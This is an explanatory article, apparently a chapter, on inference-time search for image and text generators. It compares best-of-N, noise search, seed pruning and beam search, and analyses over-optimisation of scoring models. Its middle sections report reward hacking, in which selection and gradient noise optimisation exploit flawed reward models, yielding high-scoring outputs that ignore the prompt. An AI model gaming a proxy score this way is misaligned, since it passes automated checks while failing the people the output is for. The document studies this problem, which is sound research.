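Ye and colleagues explain that earlier searches struggled because most changes to the starting noise, a grid of thousands of values, have almost no visible effect. They split the noise into a coarse pattern of broad patches and the fine variation between neighbouring points. Disturbing the coarse pattern rearranged the picture, while disturbing the fine variation by the same amount barely altered it. Their method therefore keeps the fine variation fixed and searches only the coarse pattern, which has 256 times fewer values.

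The search uses a standard technique, the cross-entropy method. It draws ten coarse patterns from a Gaussian distribution, then finishes and scores the pictures. It shifts the Gaussian's mean and spread towards those of the five best patterns found so far and draws again.

At 200 finished pictures, or 10,000 NFE, this method beat best-of-N on every score tested with SDXL and FLUX.1-dev. ImageReward was 1.62 against 1.54 on SDXL and 1.79 against 1.67 on FLUX.1-dev. The aesthetic score was 6.55 against 6.35 and 7.03 against 6.80, respectively. If ImageReward scores were Gaussian, best-of-N would need roughly 300 pictures on SDXL and 1,000 on FLUX.1-dev to match those ImageReward scores, or 1.5 and 5 times as many.

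Ye and colleagues then extended the budget to 1,000 pictures on SDXL, with the aesthetic predictor as the verifier. Best-of-N's score rose in what they describe as a logarithmic-like way and flattened beyond 200 pictures, while their own method showed no sign of levelling off. This directly supports sustained gains, but it comes from one generator and a score that ignores the prompt. The spread of the search distribution also shrank during the search and settled at a small value, so later candidates increasingly resembled each other. That would normally slow the gains at some point beyond the tested range.

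The same cross-entropy method applied to the whole noise, coarse and fine, reached an aesthetic score of only 5.96 with 200 pictures, well below the 6.35 that best-of-N reached by sampling blindly. Over the coarse pattern alone, random search reached 6.28 and the cross-entropy method reached 6.49. Using earlier scores helped only when the search was limited to the coarse pattern, the part of the noise that mattered.

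### Starting with many seeds and pruning early

*Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (Guimarães and Perona, 2026) takes a simpler approach. The method starts generating more images than the compute budget could finish and drops the weakest along the way, without generating variants of good candidates.

The search method starts eight pictures with the compute needed to generate four. After a quarter of the denoising steps, it scores an estimate of each finished picture and keeps the best four. At the halfway point, it keeps the best two and finishes them. The total compute is equivalent to 8 × ¼ + 4 × ¼ + 2 × ½ = 4 full pictures. Best-of-N would try four seeds with the same number of passes.

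Guimarães and Perona compared this with best-of-N and six other guided methods on the 553 prompts of GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether the requested objects, counts, colours and positions appear. They used ImageReward as the verifier and set a budget of 256 NFE for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and 128 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which needs fewer steps per picture. The table gives the ImageReward score of the selected picture.

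| Method, at the cost of four pictures | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.655 | 1.098 | 1.336 |
| Progressive seed pruning | 0.827 | 1.224 | 1.380 |
| Breadth-first search | 0.820 | 1.247 | 1.343 |
| DSearch (tree search) | 0.783 | 1.186 | 1.144 |
| SVDD (keeps the best continuation at each step) | 0.731 | 0.682 | 1.113 |
| Rollover budget forcing | 0.670 | 1.133 | 1.253 |
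| FK-Steering | 0.640 | 1.189 | 1.294 |
| Noise trajectory search | 0.485 | 0.967 | 1.086 |

A single picture scored −0.159, 0.431 and 1.045, so best-of-N accounts for most of the improvement in every column. Only seed pruning and breadth-first search beat best-of-N on all three generators. The other five methods scored below it in 9 of 15 comparisons, and noise trajectory search scored below it on every generator. Guimarães and Perona attribute some of the losses on Stable Diffusion 3.5 to the random noise that methods that copy good candidates need during sampling to make the copies differ. That noise can spoil pictures from a generator designed to run without it. A budget of four pictures also puts tree methods at a disadvantage, because they need many finished pictures before their value estimates become reliable.

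These results are a reason for caution about the literature as a whole, because each guided method did well in the paper that introduced it but often lost its advantage with another generator, another verifier or a smaller budget.

Seed pruning produces its final picture from one of the original seeds, so with this schedule it can never do better than best-of-N with twice the budget. If the scores were Gaussian, it captured about 40 to 55% of the gain from that doubling. When Guimarães and Perona raised the budget to the compute needed for 16 pictures, the shortfall shrank because the intermediate rankings became safer to prune on. Even with perfect pruning, this schedule would only halve the compute needed to reach any given score, which shifts the curve without making it steeper.

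More aggressive pruning could in principle try far more seeds with the same 256 passes. With 64 denoising steps, it could start 64 seeds by keeping half after the first step and halving the number again each time the step count doubled. The compute needed would then grow only with the logarithm of the number of seeds. But this would require reliable scores after a single step, when the picture is still nearly all noise. Guimarães and Perona searched over many schedules with the same total compute, and the best ones gave little or no improvement over the default.

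### Beam search on an autoregressive generator

Riise and colleagues give the clearest numbers for a steeper curve. Infinity-2B generates each picture in 13 passes, and a search can intervene at each one. In one of their settings, beam search tries five continuations of each of three partial pictures at every pass. It completes and scores all 15 pictures, then keeps the three partial pictures that led to the best results. Over 13 passes, it completes 195 pictures.

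Beam search also needs less compute per picture because it reuses the shared beginnings. Completing a picture takes 13 passes at the first point and one at the last, for an average of seven. The 195 pictures therefore take 1,365 NFE instead of 2,535. The table shows results on DrawBench with ImageReward as the verifier, where a single picture scores 0.94.

| Finished pictures | Random search, NFE | Random search, ImageReward | Beam search, NFE | Beam search, ImageReward |
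|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 702 | 1.41 | 377 | 1.46 |
| 195 | 2,535 | 1.48 | 1,365 | 1.59 |
| 390 | 5,070 | 1.52 | 2,730 | 1.68 |

At nearly equal compute, beam search scored 1.68 with 2,730 NFE and random search scored 1.48 with 2,535. Beam search scored higher with 1,365 NFE than random search did with 5,070.

Beam search's lead over random search at the same number of pictures grew with the budget, from 0.05 to 0.11 to 0.16. From 54 to 390 pictures, beam search gained 0.22 and random search 0.11, so each doubling of the budget raised beam search's score about twice as much. With the aesthetic predictor as the verifier, beam search rose from 6.94 to 7.75, three times the gain of random search, which rose from 6.92 to 7.19. A constant saving cannot produce this pattern, which resembles the 13-decision example, where search made the curve steeper.

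Three budgets spanning less than three doublings are still weak evidence about a slope. The researchers also changed the search design as they raised the budget, from two partial pictures with two continuations each to three with ten, so some of the extra gain may come from a better design at the larger budgets. A greedy version that keeps only one partial picture did almost as well at 195 pictures, with 1.58, but fell behind at 390, with 1.62.

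Riise and colleagues think search works well on Infinity-2B because of the model's discrete, step-by-step structure. They cite the failure of local search on FLUX.1-dev as a sign that continuous noise is poorly suited to search. Ye and colleagues later beat best-of-N on FLUX.1-dev by searching only the coarse part of the noise, so continuous noise does not rule out effective search. It still seems plausible that autoregressive generators are better suited to it, because they fix a picture's layout in a few early passes that the search can reuse, while diffusion models have no such ready-made decision points.

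### The missing power law

No published paper appears to report a power law with a stated exponent for a preference or aesthetic score. Some descriptions of this view still suggest that search replaces logarithmic growth with a power law, in which the score grows in proportion to compute raised to a fixed exponent. The papers by Jain et al., Ye et al., and He et al. all show rising curves but don't fit a formula to them. Over a short range, a steeper logarithmic curve can look much like a power law.

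A power law in the score would be a very strong result. Where the best-of-N score grows as log N, matching a search whose score grows as a power of compute would take exponentially many samples. The 13-decision example shows one way this could happen. With four options at each of T decisions, the gain is 1.03σ√T for 4T trials, a power law in compute with exponent ½. But this growth continues only as long as the picture can be split into more independent decisions, and Infinity-2B has 13. Beyond that, extra compute can only add options to each decision, and the score grows slowly again.

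Ye and colleagues derive a power law for how strongly a small change in the starting noise affects the finished picture. The effect is proportional to the change's spatial frequency raised to the power −β/2, so finer changes have less effect. They estimate β at about 1.29 for the compressed image representation that SDXL uses, which makes the exponent about −0.65. The law explains why searching the coarse pattern of the noise works, but it does not predict how the reward grows with the number of pictures.

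The best-known power law for repeated sampling comes from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*. They had language models attempt maths, coding and proof problems up to thousands of times and measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. On a set of real software bugs, coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. For many models and tasks, they could describe coverage c with the formula

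log c ≈ a·k^b

where a and b are negative constants fitted to each case. The quantity that follows the power law is thus the logarithm of coverage, which shrinks towards zero as coverage approaches 100%.

The share of problems left unsolved can follow a power law in the number of attempts when some problems are easier than others. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. But if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, the average share still unsolved is 1/(k + 1), a power law. Further attempts help by solving more of the hard problems, so the gains don't require improving answers that are already correct.

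Ye and colleagues cite this work as an "inference-time scaling law" when they introduce their own budget curves, but coverage is different from a preference score. Coverage measures whether at least one sample is correct, and for code, a test can then find that sample. A preference score has no threshold for correctness, and the search has to pick one output with a fallible scoring model. When Brown and colleagues had no automatic check and chose answers with a reward model or a majority vote, their results levelled off after several hundred samples, even though coverage was still rising.

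## The case that large budgets exploit the scoring model

On a more pessimistic view, the quality of the selected output eventually falls instead of leveling off, because a large enough sample will contain outputs that the scoring model badly overrates.

In one example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a language model answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" thousands of times, and a small scoring model picked the best answer from progressively larger samples. A much larger scoring model then graded each pick. The small model's score is the proxy reward, and the large model's grade is the gold reward.

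| Answers sampled | Answer picked | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling reply about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Ten answers were enough to find the sponge. With larger samples, the selected answer became a tornado, which had a much higher proxy reward and a much lower gold reward. The gold reward recovered at 30,000 answers, but only because the large model scored a pothole above a sponge, so its scores are imperfect too. Results for single questions vary erratically like this, and the trend is much clearer when averaged over many questions.

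Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's worth. In best-of-N, if a score is the sum of true quality and an error, the top-scoring candidate will usually have both good quality and a large error in its favour. Whether more sampling helps depends on how these two parts grow as N increases.

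### When quality keeps rising

In the simplest case, quality and error are independent and both follow Gaussian distributions. Gao and colleagues show that average quality then rises in a straight line with the score. The slope is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

which equals ρ², the square of the correlation between score and quality. The same share of the winner's lead is therefore real at every budget.

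At a correlation of 0.5, that share is a quarter. The best of 16 pandas led the middling one by 1 point, so 0.25 points of the lead would be real quality and 0.75 would be error. The best of 1,000 would lead by about 1.8 points, with 0.45 real and 1.35 error. The error would nearly double, but the picture would still be better because the real gain also grows. A widening gap between proxy and gold reward is therefore not enough to show over-optimisation. In the Gaussian case, the gold gain slows with the proxy gain but never reverses.

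Gao and colleagues also prove that almost the same straight line holds for other error distributions, as long as quality is Gaussian and the errors stay within a narrow range.

### Rare errors at the top of the scale

If large errors are more common than exceptional quality, the highest scores will come mostly from errors, because a candidate can reach a very high score through either. When quality is Gaussian, the gain in quality levels off with more sampling if the error has an exponential tail, and eventually shrinks back towards zero if the error has a power-law tail. Yano and colleagues credit a 2024 paper by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso with the argument that reward-model errors dominate at high rewards, especially when the tails are heavy.

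A scoring model can also be reliable on ordinary outputs and fail on a few unusual ones. Suppose it ranks pictures perfectly, except that one picture in 1,000 has garish colours, is only average in quality and still gets a higher score than any normal picture. A batch of N pictures contains no garish ones with probability 0.999^N. The expected gain in quality from picking the top-scoring picture is then about 1.74 standard deviations at 16 pictures and 2.20 at 64, peaks at around 140 pictures, and falls to 2.19 at 256 and 1.19 at 1,000.

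An ordinary accuracy test would hardly detect this flaw. In 1,000 random pairs of pictures, only about two pictures would be garish, so the scoring model would still choose correctly almost every time. But with a budget of 1,000 pictures, the program would return a garish one 63% of the time. If garish pictures were worse than average, a large budget could give worse results than a single draw.

### A formula for the rise and fall

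Finding the turning point takes a very large number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a model in place of people. This "gold" model was a scoring model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human preferences. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, 90,000 of which the team used to train proxy scoring models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters generated the answers, a proxy selected one, and the gold model scored it. All these models used the GPT-3 architecture, so the experiment is now partly of historical interest.

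The team measured the gold reward against the KL divergence, which for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N. When N is large, this is close to log N − 1, so each doubling of N adds about 0.69.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward follows

gold reward = d(a − b·d)

where zero is the average for a single answer, and a and b depend on the proxy. With b = 0, the gold reward would grow in proportion to d, much as it does in the Gaussian case. The researchers attribute the b term mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy's score may keep rising with length even after extra length stops helping.

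The team chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it accurately predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b and reached higher gold rewards. With a larger generator, selection helped less, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The team also varied the amount of preference data but, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, did not identify an explicit law for its effect.

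The main weakness is that the experiment used a model instead of human judges. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two scoring models may make similar errors, in which case the proxy would look safer than it would with human judges.

There is some evidence of the same rise and fall in training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, and uses GPT-4's judgements as the gold reward. The win rates fitted d(a − b log d), the formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, but a quadratic in d, like the best-of-N formula, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall therefore seems better established than the exact formula.

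### How sharply the safe budget changes

According to the best-of-N formula, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). The budget at the peak is roughly

N ≈ exp(1 + a²/(4b²))

The table sets a to 1 and compares two values of b. These are illustrative values, not measurements.

| N | Gold reward if b = 0.2 | Gold reward if b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
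| 16 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 1.15 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 1.22 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 1.22 | 0.40 |
| 60,000 | 1.16 | 0.16 |

The peak is near N = 1,400 when b is 0.2 and near N = 43 when b is 0.3. Raising b by half cuts the safe budget by a factor of about 33 because the ratio a/b is squared inside an exponential. A budget that works well with one scoring model may be far too large for another that seems only slightly worse.

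The curve is also very flat around the peak. With b at 0.2, the gold reward changes by only about 0.03 between 256 and 10,000 samples, so an experiment over that range would probably show a plateau. Someone who doesn't know which value of b applies could stop at 64 samples and lose at most 8% of the best possible gain. If they went to 1,000, they would lose almost nothing if b is 0.2, but 21% if b is 0.3.

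### Four possible curves

Khalaf and colleagues study the same problem without assuming a particular formula. They rank all outputs by proxy reward and look at how true reward changes along the ranking. A larger N puts more weight on the top of the ranking, so whether quality rises or falls at very large budgets depends on whether true reward rises or falls toward the top.

Yano and colleagues reach a similar classification for problems with a right answer. In their analysis, the result depends on whether the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. The average scores of the two groups matter most at small budgets, while the upper tails determine the result at large ones. If the scores are Gaussian, the group with the wider spread produces the top score at large budgets.

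| Quality as N grows | True reward along the ranking, in Khalaf and colleagues' theory | Gaussian scores, in Yano and colleagues' theory |
|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Rises at both the bottom and the top | Correct answers have the higher average and the wider spread |
| Rises, then falls | Rises at the bottom, falls at the top | Correct answers have the higher average, incorrect ones the wider spread |
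| Falls, then rises | Falls at the bottom, rises at the top | Incorrect answers have the higher average, correct ones the wider spread |
| Falls throughout | Falls at both the bottom and the top | Incorrect answers have the higher average and the wider spread |

The curve can turn more than once, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it turns at most once for any bounded true reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 for outputs between the 30th and 80th percentiles by score and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for everything else. The expected reward then rises from 0.50 for one draw to 0.55 for the best of two, falls to 0.03 for the best of 20 and rises to almost 1 for the best of 10,000. The claim holds if true reward changes direction at most once along the ranking. Without that condition, a fall at moderate budgets doesn't rule out a later recovery.

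Their first experiment used 60,000 answers to one summarisation prompt. They set the true reward equal to the proxy, except among the top-scoring answers, where they made the true reward fall as the proxy rose. As N grew, best-of-N improved and then got worse, as the theory predicts. When the two rewards disagreed only in the top 5%, plain best-of-N did noticeably worse than a more cautious selection rule by about 50 samples. This is unsurprising because 50 samples have a 92% chance of including at least one answer from the top 5%.

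A second experiment used trained proxies. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters produced 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, and a reward model trained on human preferences provided the true reward. The proxies had 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. In some runs, the true reward peaked and then fell, while in others the proxy conflicted with the true reward from the start. This shows that over-optimisation can arise without a planted flaw, although such small and noisy proxies make it more likely.

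### When incorrect answers have the longer tail

For Gaussian scores, Yano and colleagues estimate where the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one. If μ is the average score and σ the standard deviation, with c for correct answers and w for incorrect ones, the crossover is near

N ≈ exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

As in Gao and colleagues' formula, small differences have a huge effect. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on school maths problems, one reward model scored correct answers an average of 1.2 points higher than incorrect ones, with standard deviations of 0.70 and 1.18. By the formula, the crossover comes at about 22 samples. For Pythia-12B on harder problems, another reward model had a gap of 1.5 points and standard deviations of 1.52 and 1.58, which puts the crossover at around 10^117 samples, beyond any possible budget. These figures use averages across problems,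 so they are only rough illustrations.

A heavy tail is a risk when incorrect answers produce more of the extreme scores. If correct answers have the heavier tail, more sampling keeps helping.

Yano and colleagues tested this on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each pair. In about 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher average score but incorrect answers had the wider spread. If the scores are Gaussian, accuracy eventually falls under these conditions. The table shows accuracy for four of their six reward models, on all problems and on those where they found reward hacking.

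| Reward model | Problems | N = 32 | N = 256 | N = 1,024 | N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | All | 32.6% | 35.1% | 36.1% | 37.3% |
| | With hacking | 15.8% | 16.3% | 15.1% | 3.7% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | All | 33.1% | 35.4% | 36.5% | 37.5% |
| | With hacking | 25.2% | 25.9% | 25.6% | 17.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | All | 33.5% | 36.4% | 37.9% | 39.5% |
| | With hacking | 15.7% | 16.2% | 15.3% | 4.9% |
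| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | All | 31.5% | 33.0% | 33.7% | 34.3% |
| | With hacking | 19.0% | 18.0% | 16.4% | 5.7% |

Accuracy across all problems kept rising up to 8,192 samples with every reward model in the table, but it collapsed on many of the problems with hacking. Some of that collapse is inevitable, since the researchers grouped these problems together because hacking occurred. Still, the results show that a rising average can hide large losses on individual requests, and that the condition for an eventual fall can be common even when the fall itself would take more samples than realistic budgets allow.

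Yano and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future work. Pictures of pandas, for example, don't divide neatly into correct and incorrect ones, so a comparable test would have to check whether scores vary more among poor pictures than among good ones.

### Searching beyond the generator's normal range

Best-of-N limits exploitation of the scoring model because it can only return outputs the generator produced on its own. If a kind of output has probability p in a single draw, the best of N draws will be of that kind with probability at most Np. For example, if one panda picture in a million is almost completely black, the best of 1,000 will be almost completely black at most 0.1% of the time, even if the scoring model gives such pictures the highest possible score.

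Guided search weakens this safeguard. In the example with 13 independent decisions, picking the best of four options at each step takes 52 trials but can make a particular picture up to 4^13, or 67 million, times as likely. The KL divergence is about 8.3 (13 × 0.64), compared with 3.0 for the best of 52 whole pictures. Best-of-N would need about 10,600 pictures to reach the same divergence. If Gao and colleagues' formula applied here with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak would come at a divergence of 6.25, and the search would be past it.

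That comparison is only suggestive, because Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise. The two methods looked more alike when they compared gold reward with proxy reward. This suggests that searches that raise the verifier's score faster may also over-optimise sooner. Jain and colleagues' test is consistent with this: FK-Steering had the highest aesthetic scores but produced visibly over-optimised pictures.

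Gradient-based noise optimisation goes further. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) start with random noise, generate a picture and score it. They then calculate how a small change in each noise value would affect the score, adjust all the values to raise the score, and repeat. This method, Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), can also adjust the fresh noise that some samplers add between steps.

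Optimizing the generator's noise for a higher score can find high-scoring pictures that random sampling would almost never produce. It can also find pictures unlike anything the generator normally makes, and the scoring model may be unreliable on those. Tang and colleagues identify this as a form of reward hacking and add a penalty for improbable noise.

*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the penalty was not enough. When DNO was used with the aesthetic predictor on the prompt "generate an image of a fly", the resulting image scored high but did not show a fly. With a score that measured only darkness, DNO produced an almost black picture and left out the white cat in the prompt. The darkness score is an artificial stress test, but researchers commonly use the aesthetic predictor.

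Zhai and colleagues also measured how the pictures changed as DNO used more compute. They ran 50 rounds of optimisation with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 45 animal prompts. The estimated distance from the generator's normal output grew substantially with the number of rounds. It stayed near zero for their own method, MIRA, which penalises this distance directly.

Because MIRA is designed to keep that estimate low, a separate measure is more convincing. The team compared both methods' pictures with 900 ordinary ones using CMMD, which measures the distance between two sets of images. DNO scored 0.281 and MIRA 0.063, where lower means closer to the ordinary pictures.

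In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA's pictures to DNO's in 80.3% of comparisons. With SDXL, a stronger generator, and HPSv2 as the scoring model, MIRA won only 55.8%. Both the generator and the scoring model changed between these tests, so it's unclear which caused the drop. HPSv2 does take the prompt into account, which should make it harder for a picture without the fly to get a high score.

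Simple sampling may beat gradient optimisation when the scoring model is weak. On the animal prompts, with the aesthetic predictor as the scoring model, GPT-4o preferred MIRA to DNO 80% of the time and to best-of-50 sampling 62% of the time. If these preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, GPT-4o would prefer best-of-50 to DNO about 71% of the time.

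## Can the data tell a logarithm from a power law?

Defenders of logarithmic returns and defenders of better search disagree about how fast the verifier's own score can rise, which is a separate question from whether people like the results. We should be able to test this with published scores. The most useful ones come from random search on Infinity-2B. Riise and colleagues found that the best of 54, 195 and 390 images scored 0.47, 0.54 and 0.58 ImageReward points above the single-image average of 0.94.

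Fitting the gain over a single image is safer than fitting the score itself, because a power-law fit depends on where zero is, and ImageReward's zero is arbitrary. Adding a constant to every score would change the exponent of a power law but not the slope of a logarithm.

### Four curves through the same points

A logarithm with a slope of about 0.039 points per doubling fits all three gains to within rounding, and so does a power law in which the gain grows as N^0.106. Two other curves also fit: one that levels off at a ceiling, and one derived from a Gaussian upper tail, which uses E(N), the expected best of N draws from a standard Gaussian.

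| Curve for the gain | 1 image | 54 | 195 | 390 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.58 | – | – | – |
| Power law: 0.307 × N^0.1064 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 1.05 |
| Logarithm: 0.248 + 0.0386 × log₂ N | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Gaussian tail: 0.102 + 0.1615 × E(N) | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
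| Ceiling: 0.775 × (1 − N^−0.23) | 0 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

These fits and forecasts are new calculations from the rounded averages in Riise and colleagues' paper, not results they published, and three points can support little more than a comparison. Even at 1,000 images, the highest and lowest curves differ by only about 0.02 points. At 100,000 images, the power law gives 1.05 and the logarithm 0.89, so the forecast depends more on the choice of curve than on the measurements.

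The logarithm and the power law differ little in practice. If ImageReward measured people's taste perfectly on the Bradley–Terry scale, then after 100,000 images people would prefer a picture with the power law's predicted score to one with the logarithm's about 54% of the time. Generating that many images with Infinity-2B would take about 22 hours per prompt, at 0.8 seconds per image on the researchers' hardware.

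The gain at one image must be zero, but the logarithm misses this by 0.25 points and the power law by 0.31, each about half of random search's total gain. The formula that Riise and colleagues give for the whole range from 1 to 500 images is therefore at best an approximation. Either law could still hold for large budgets, because the first few draws depend on the bulk of the score distribution and later ones on its upper tail. Li and colleagues found lopsided distributions with a Gaussian upper tail, and a curve fitted to such a tail need not give the right value at N = 1.

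The curve with a ceiling does start at zero, but that isn't enough reason to prefer it. It implies that the average ImageReward on these prompts can never exceed about 1.72 with this generator. That limit also applies to beam search, which can only return pictures that random sampling could in principle have produced, and beam search has already reached 1.68. If a somewhat larger beam search clearly passed 1.72, it would rule the curve out.

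Riise and colleagues plotted a nearly straight line up to 500 images, but its right-hand end is weaker evidence than it looks. All the subsets for a prompt come from the same 500 images, so large subsets overlap heavily and mostly have the same few winners. With 200 prompts, random variation in the winning scores adds an uncertainty of roughly 0.005 points, about as much as the rounding does.

Longer runs exist for text, and they don't support a power law. Gao and colleagues tried to fit a formula to the proxy reward as well as the gold reward, with up to 60,000 answers per question, but found none that fit the proxy reward well. A straight line in the square root of the KL divergence looked about right but fit poorly, and their other formula predicted scores that were too low at large budgets. The proxy reward did eventually seem to grow roughly linearly with that square root, which at large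 budgets would mean growth like √(log N), as with a Gaussian tail.

### A higher curve or a steeper one

If search needs a fifth of the compute to reach the same score at every budget, a logarithmic law shifts the curve upwards by a constant amount, about 0.09 points on Infinity-2B. Under the power law, the same reduction in compute multiplies every gain by 5^0.106, or 1.19, so the lead in points grows with budget even though search has not become more efficient. A widening lead is therefore not enough to show that search improves with budget, because that would require the reduction in compute to grow too.

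Beam search on Infinity-2B appears to pass this test, since it gained about 0.077 points per doubling, compared with 0.039 for random search. The table shows roughly how many random images would match each beam search score, estimated from the two fitted curves.

| Beam search | ImageReward | Random images needed, logarithm | Random images needed, power law | Saving in NFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
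| 54 images, 377 NFE | 1.46 | 130 | 140 | About 5 times |
| 195 images, 1,365 NFE | 1.59 | 1,400 | 1,100 | 11 to 13 times |
| 390 images, 2,730 NFE | 1.68 | 6,900 | 3,900 | 18 to 33 times |

The last row extrapolates far beyond the data, so its numbers are very rough. But the saving grows on both curves, whichever shape is right. Under the power law, a constant saving would double the slope only if beam search used almost 700 times less compute at every budget, and at 54 images it used about 5 times less. The conclusion is still uncertain because the search design changed between budgets.

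There is also a theoretical reason to expect the saving to grow. Li and colleagues analyse a two-stage search for text. The model writes several openings (of 100 tokens each, in their tests) and completes each one a few times. The program uses the best of those completions to estimate the upper tail of the scores each opening can lead to. It then uses the rest of the budget on the opening with the highest predicted maximum.

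They prove a guarantee for a simple case in which openings differ in average score by a Gaussian amount and completions of each opening vary by another. For a large enough budget N, the search scores at least as high as best-of-N with a budget of N^(1+γ), where

γ = √2·t / (4(t + 1)√(1 + t²))

and t is the spread among completions divided by the spread among openings. If either source of variation vanishes, γ goes to zero, since there is then only one stage worth searching. The formula peaks at t = 1, where γ is 1/8. At that value a budget of 1,000 does the work of about 2,400, and a budget of a million does the work of 5.6 million.

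This curve is only slightly steeper. Raising N to the power 1.125 makes a logarithmic slope 12.5% steeper, and with Gaussian scores, which grow like √(log N), the improvement is about 6%. The result is a lower bound, so the real advantage may be larger. But a saving that grows as a power of the budget only multiplies the logarithm by a larger constant, so growth remains logarithmic rather than becoming a power law. In Li and colleagues' experiments on competition maths, the search matched best-of-1,000 with 500 samples in one setting. That twofold saving is useful, but a measurement at a single budget gives little information about the slope.

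Training the generator can also change the shape of the curve, raising the score for a single picture but reducing the gain from extra ones. Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with versions fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, which rewards the generator for high-scoring pictures. They generated 128 pictures for each of 800 difficult prompts that specified several objects and how many of each, such as "two flamingos and five pink rabbits". With a single picture, one fine-tuned version scored 0.235 and the original scored 0.180. The original had caught up by 32 pictures, and at 128 it led by 0.685 to 0.666.

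Fine-tuning had improved typical pictures but made the best ones slightly worse, so a comparison at one budget can favour the generator that improves more slowly with extra samples. When Wang and Ying fine-tuned on PickScore and measured HPSv2 instead, the fine-tuned model's lead stayed roughly constant as the number of pictures grew, as it would if fine-tuning shifted the whole curve upward.

### How the unit changes the curve

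The score on those difficult prompts runs from 0 to 1, and the upper limit flattens the curve. For the original generator, the gain per doubling fell from 0.083 between 4 and 8 pictures to 0.070 between 16 and 32 and 0.056 between 64 and 128, so the score grew more slowly than a logarithm. But the same results are also close to a power law in the gap to a perfect score, which shrank by 12 to 15% with every doubling from 4 pictures on.

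Win rates show the problem even more clearly. Imagine a perfect judge who always picks the better picture, and a verifier that agrees with the judge exactly. Compare the best of N pictures with one new random picture. All N + 1 are equally likely to be the best, so the selected picture wins with probability

N / (N + 1)

That is 94% at 16 pictures and 99.9% at 1,000. On this measure, sampling seems to have stopped helping long before 1,000.

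The best of 2N pictures beats the best of N others two times in three, whatever N is, because that is how often the best of all 3N pictures falls in the larger group. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 pictures therefore gives the same win rate as going from one to two. This holds for any generator, as long as the draws are independent and there are no ties.

The same results can follow a saturating curve, a power law or a logarithm, depending on the unit. The win rate saturates as N grows. The odds against a single picture are N to 1, so they follow a power law with exponent 1. The corresponding Bradley–Terry rating is log N, so it grows exactly logarithmically, and each doubling of N adds 120 points on the Elo scale used in chess.

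*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) gives trained agents Elo ratings based on simulated matches between them, because raw rewards do not track learning smoothly. Elo is already a logarithmic scale, so the study fits a straight line against the logarithm of compute where other studies would fit a power law.

Real judges are noisy, so the size of an improvement matters as well as its direction. Suppose the quality of the panda pictures is Gaussian, with the spread of 0.57 points estimated earlier, and people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Even if the verifier ranked the pictures perfectly, people would prefer the best of two to a single picture about 57% of the time. They would prefer the best of 32 to the best of 16 about 54% of the time, and the best of 2,000 to the best of 1,000 about 53% of the time. Each doubling helps less than the last because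 the gap in quality between successive winners shrinks. With an exponential tail, the gap would stay nearly constant, and so would the win rate.

### Flat after eight images, or still rising at 500?

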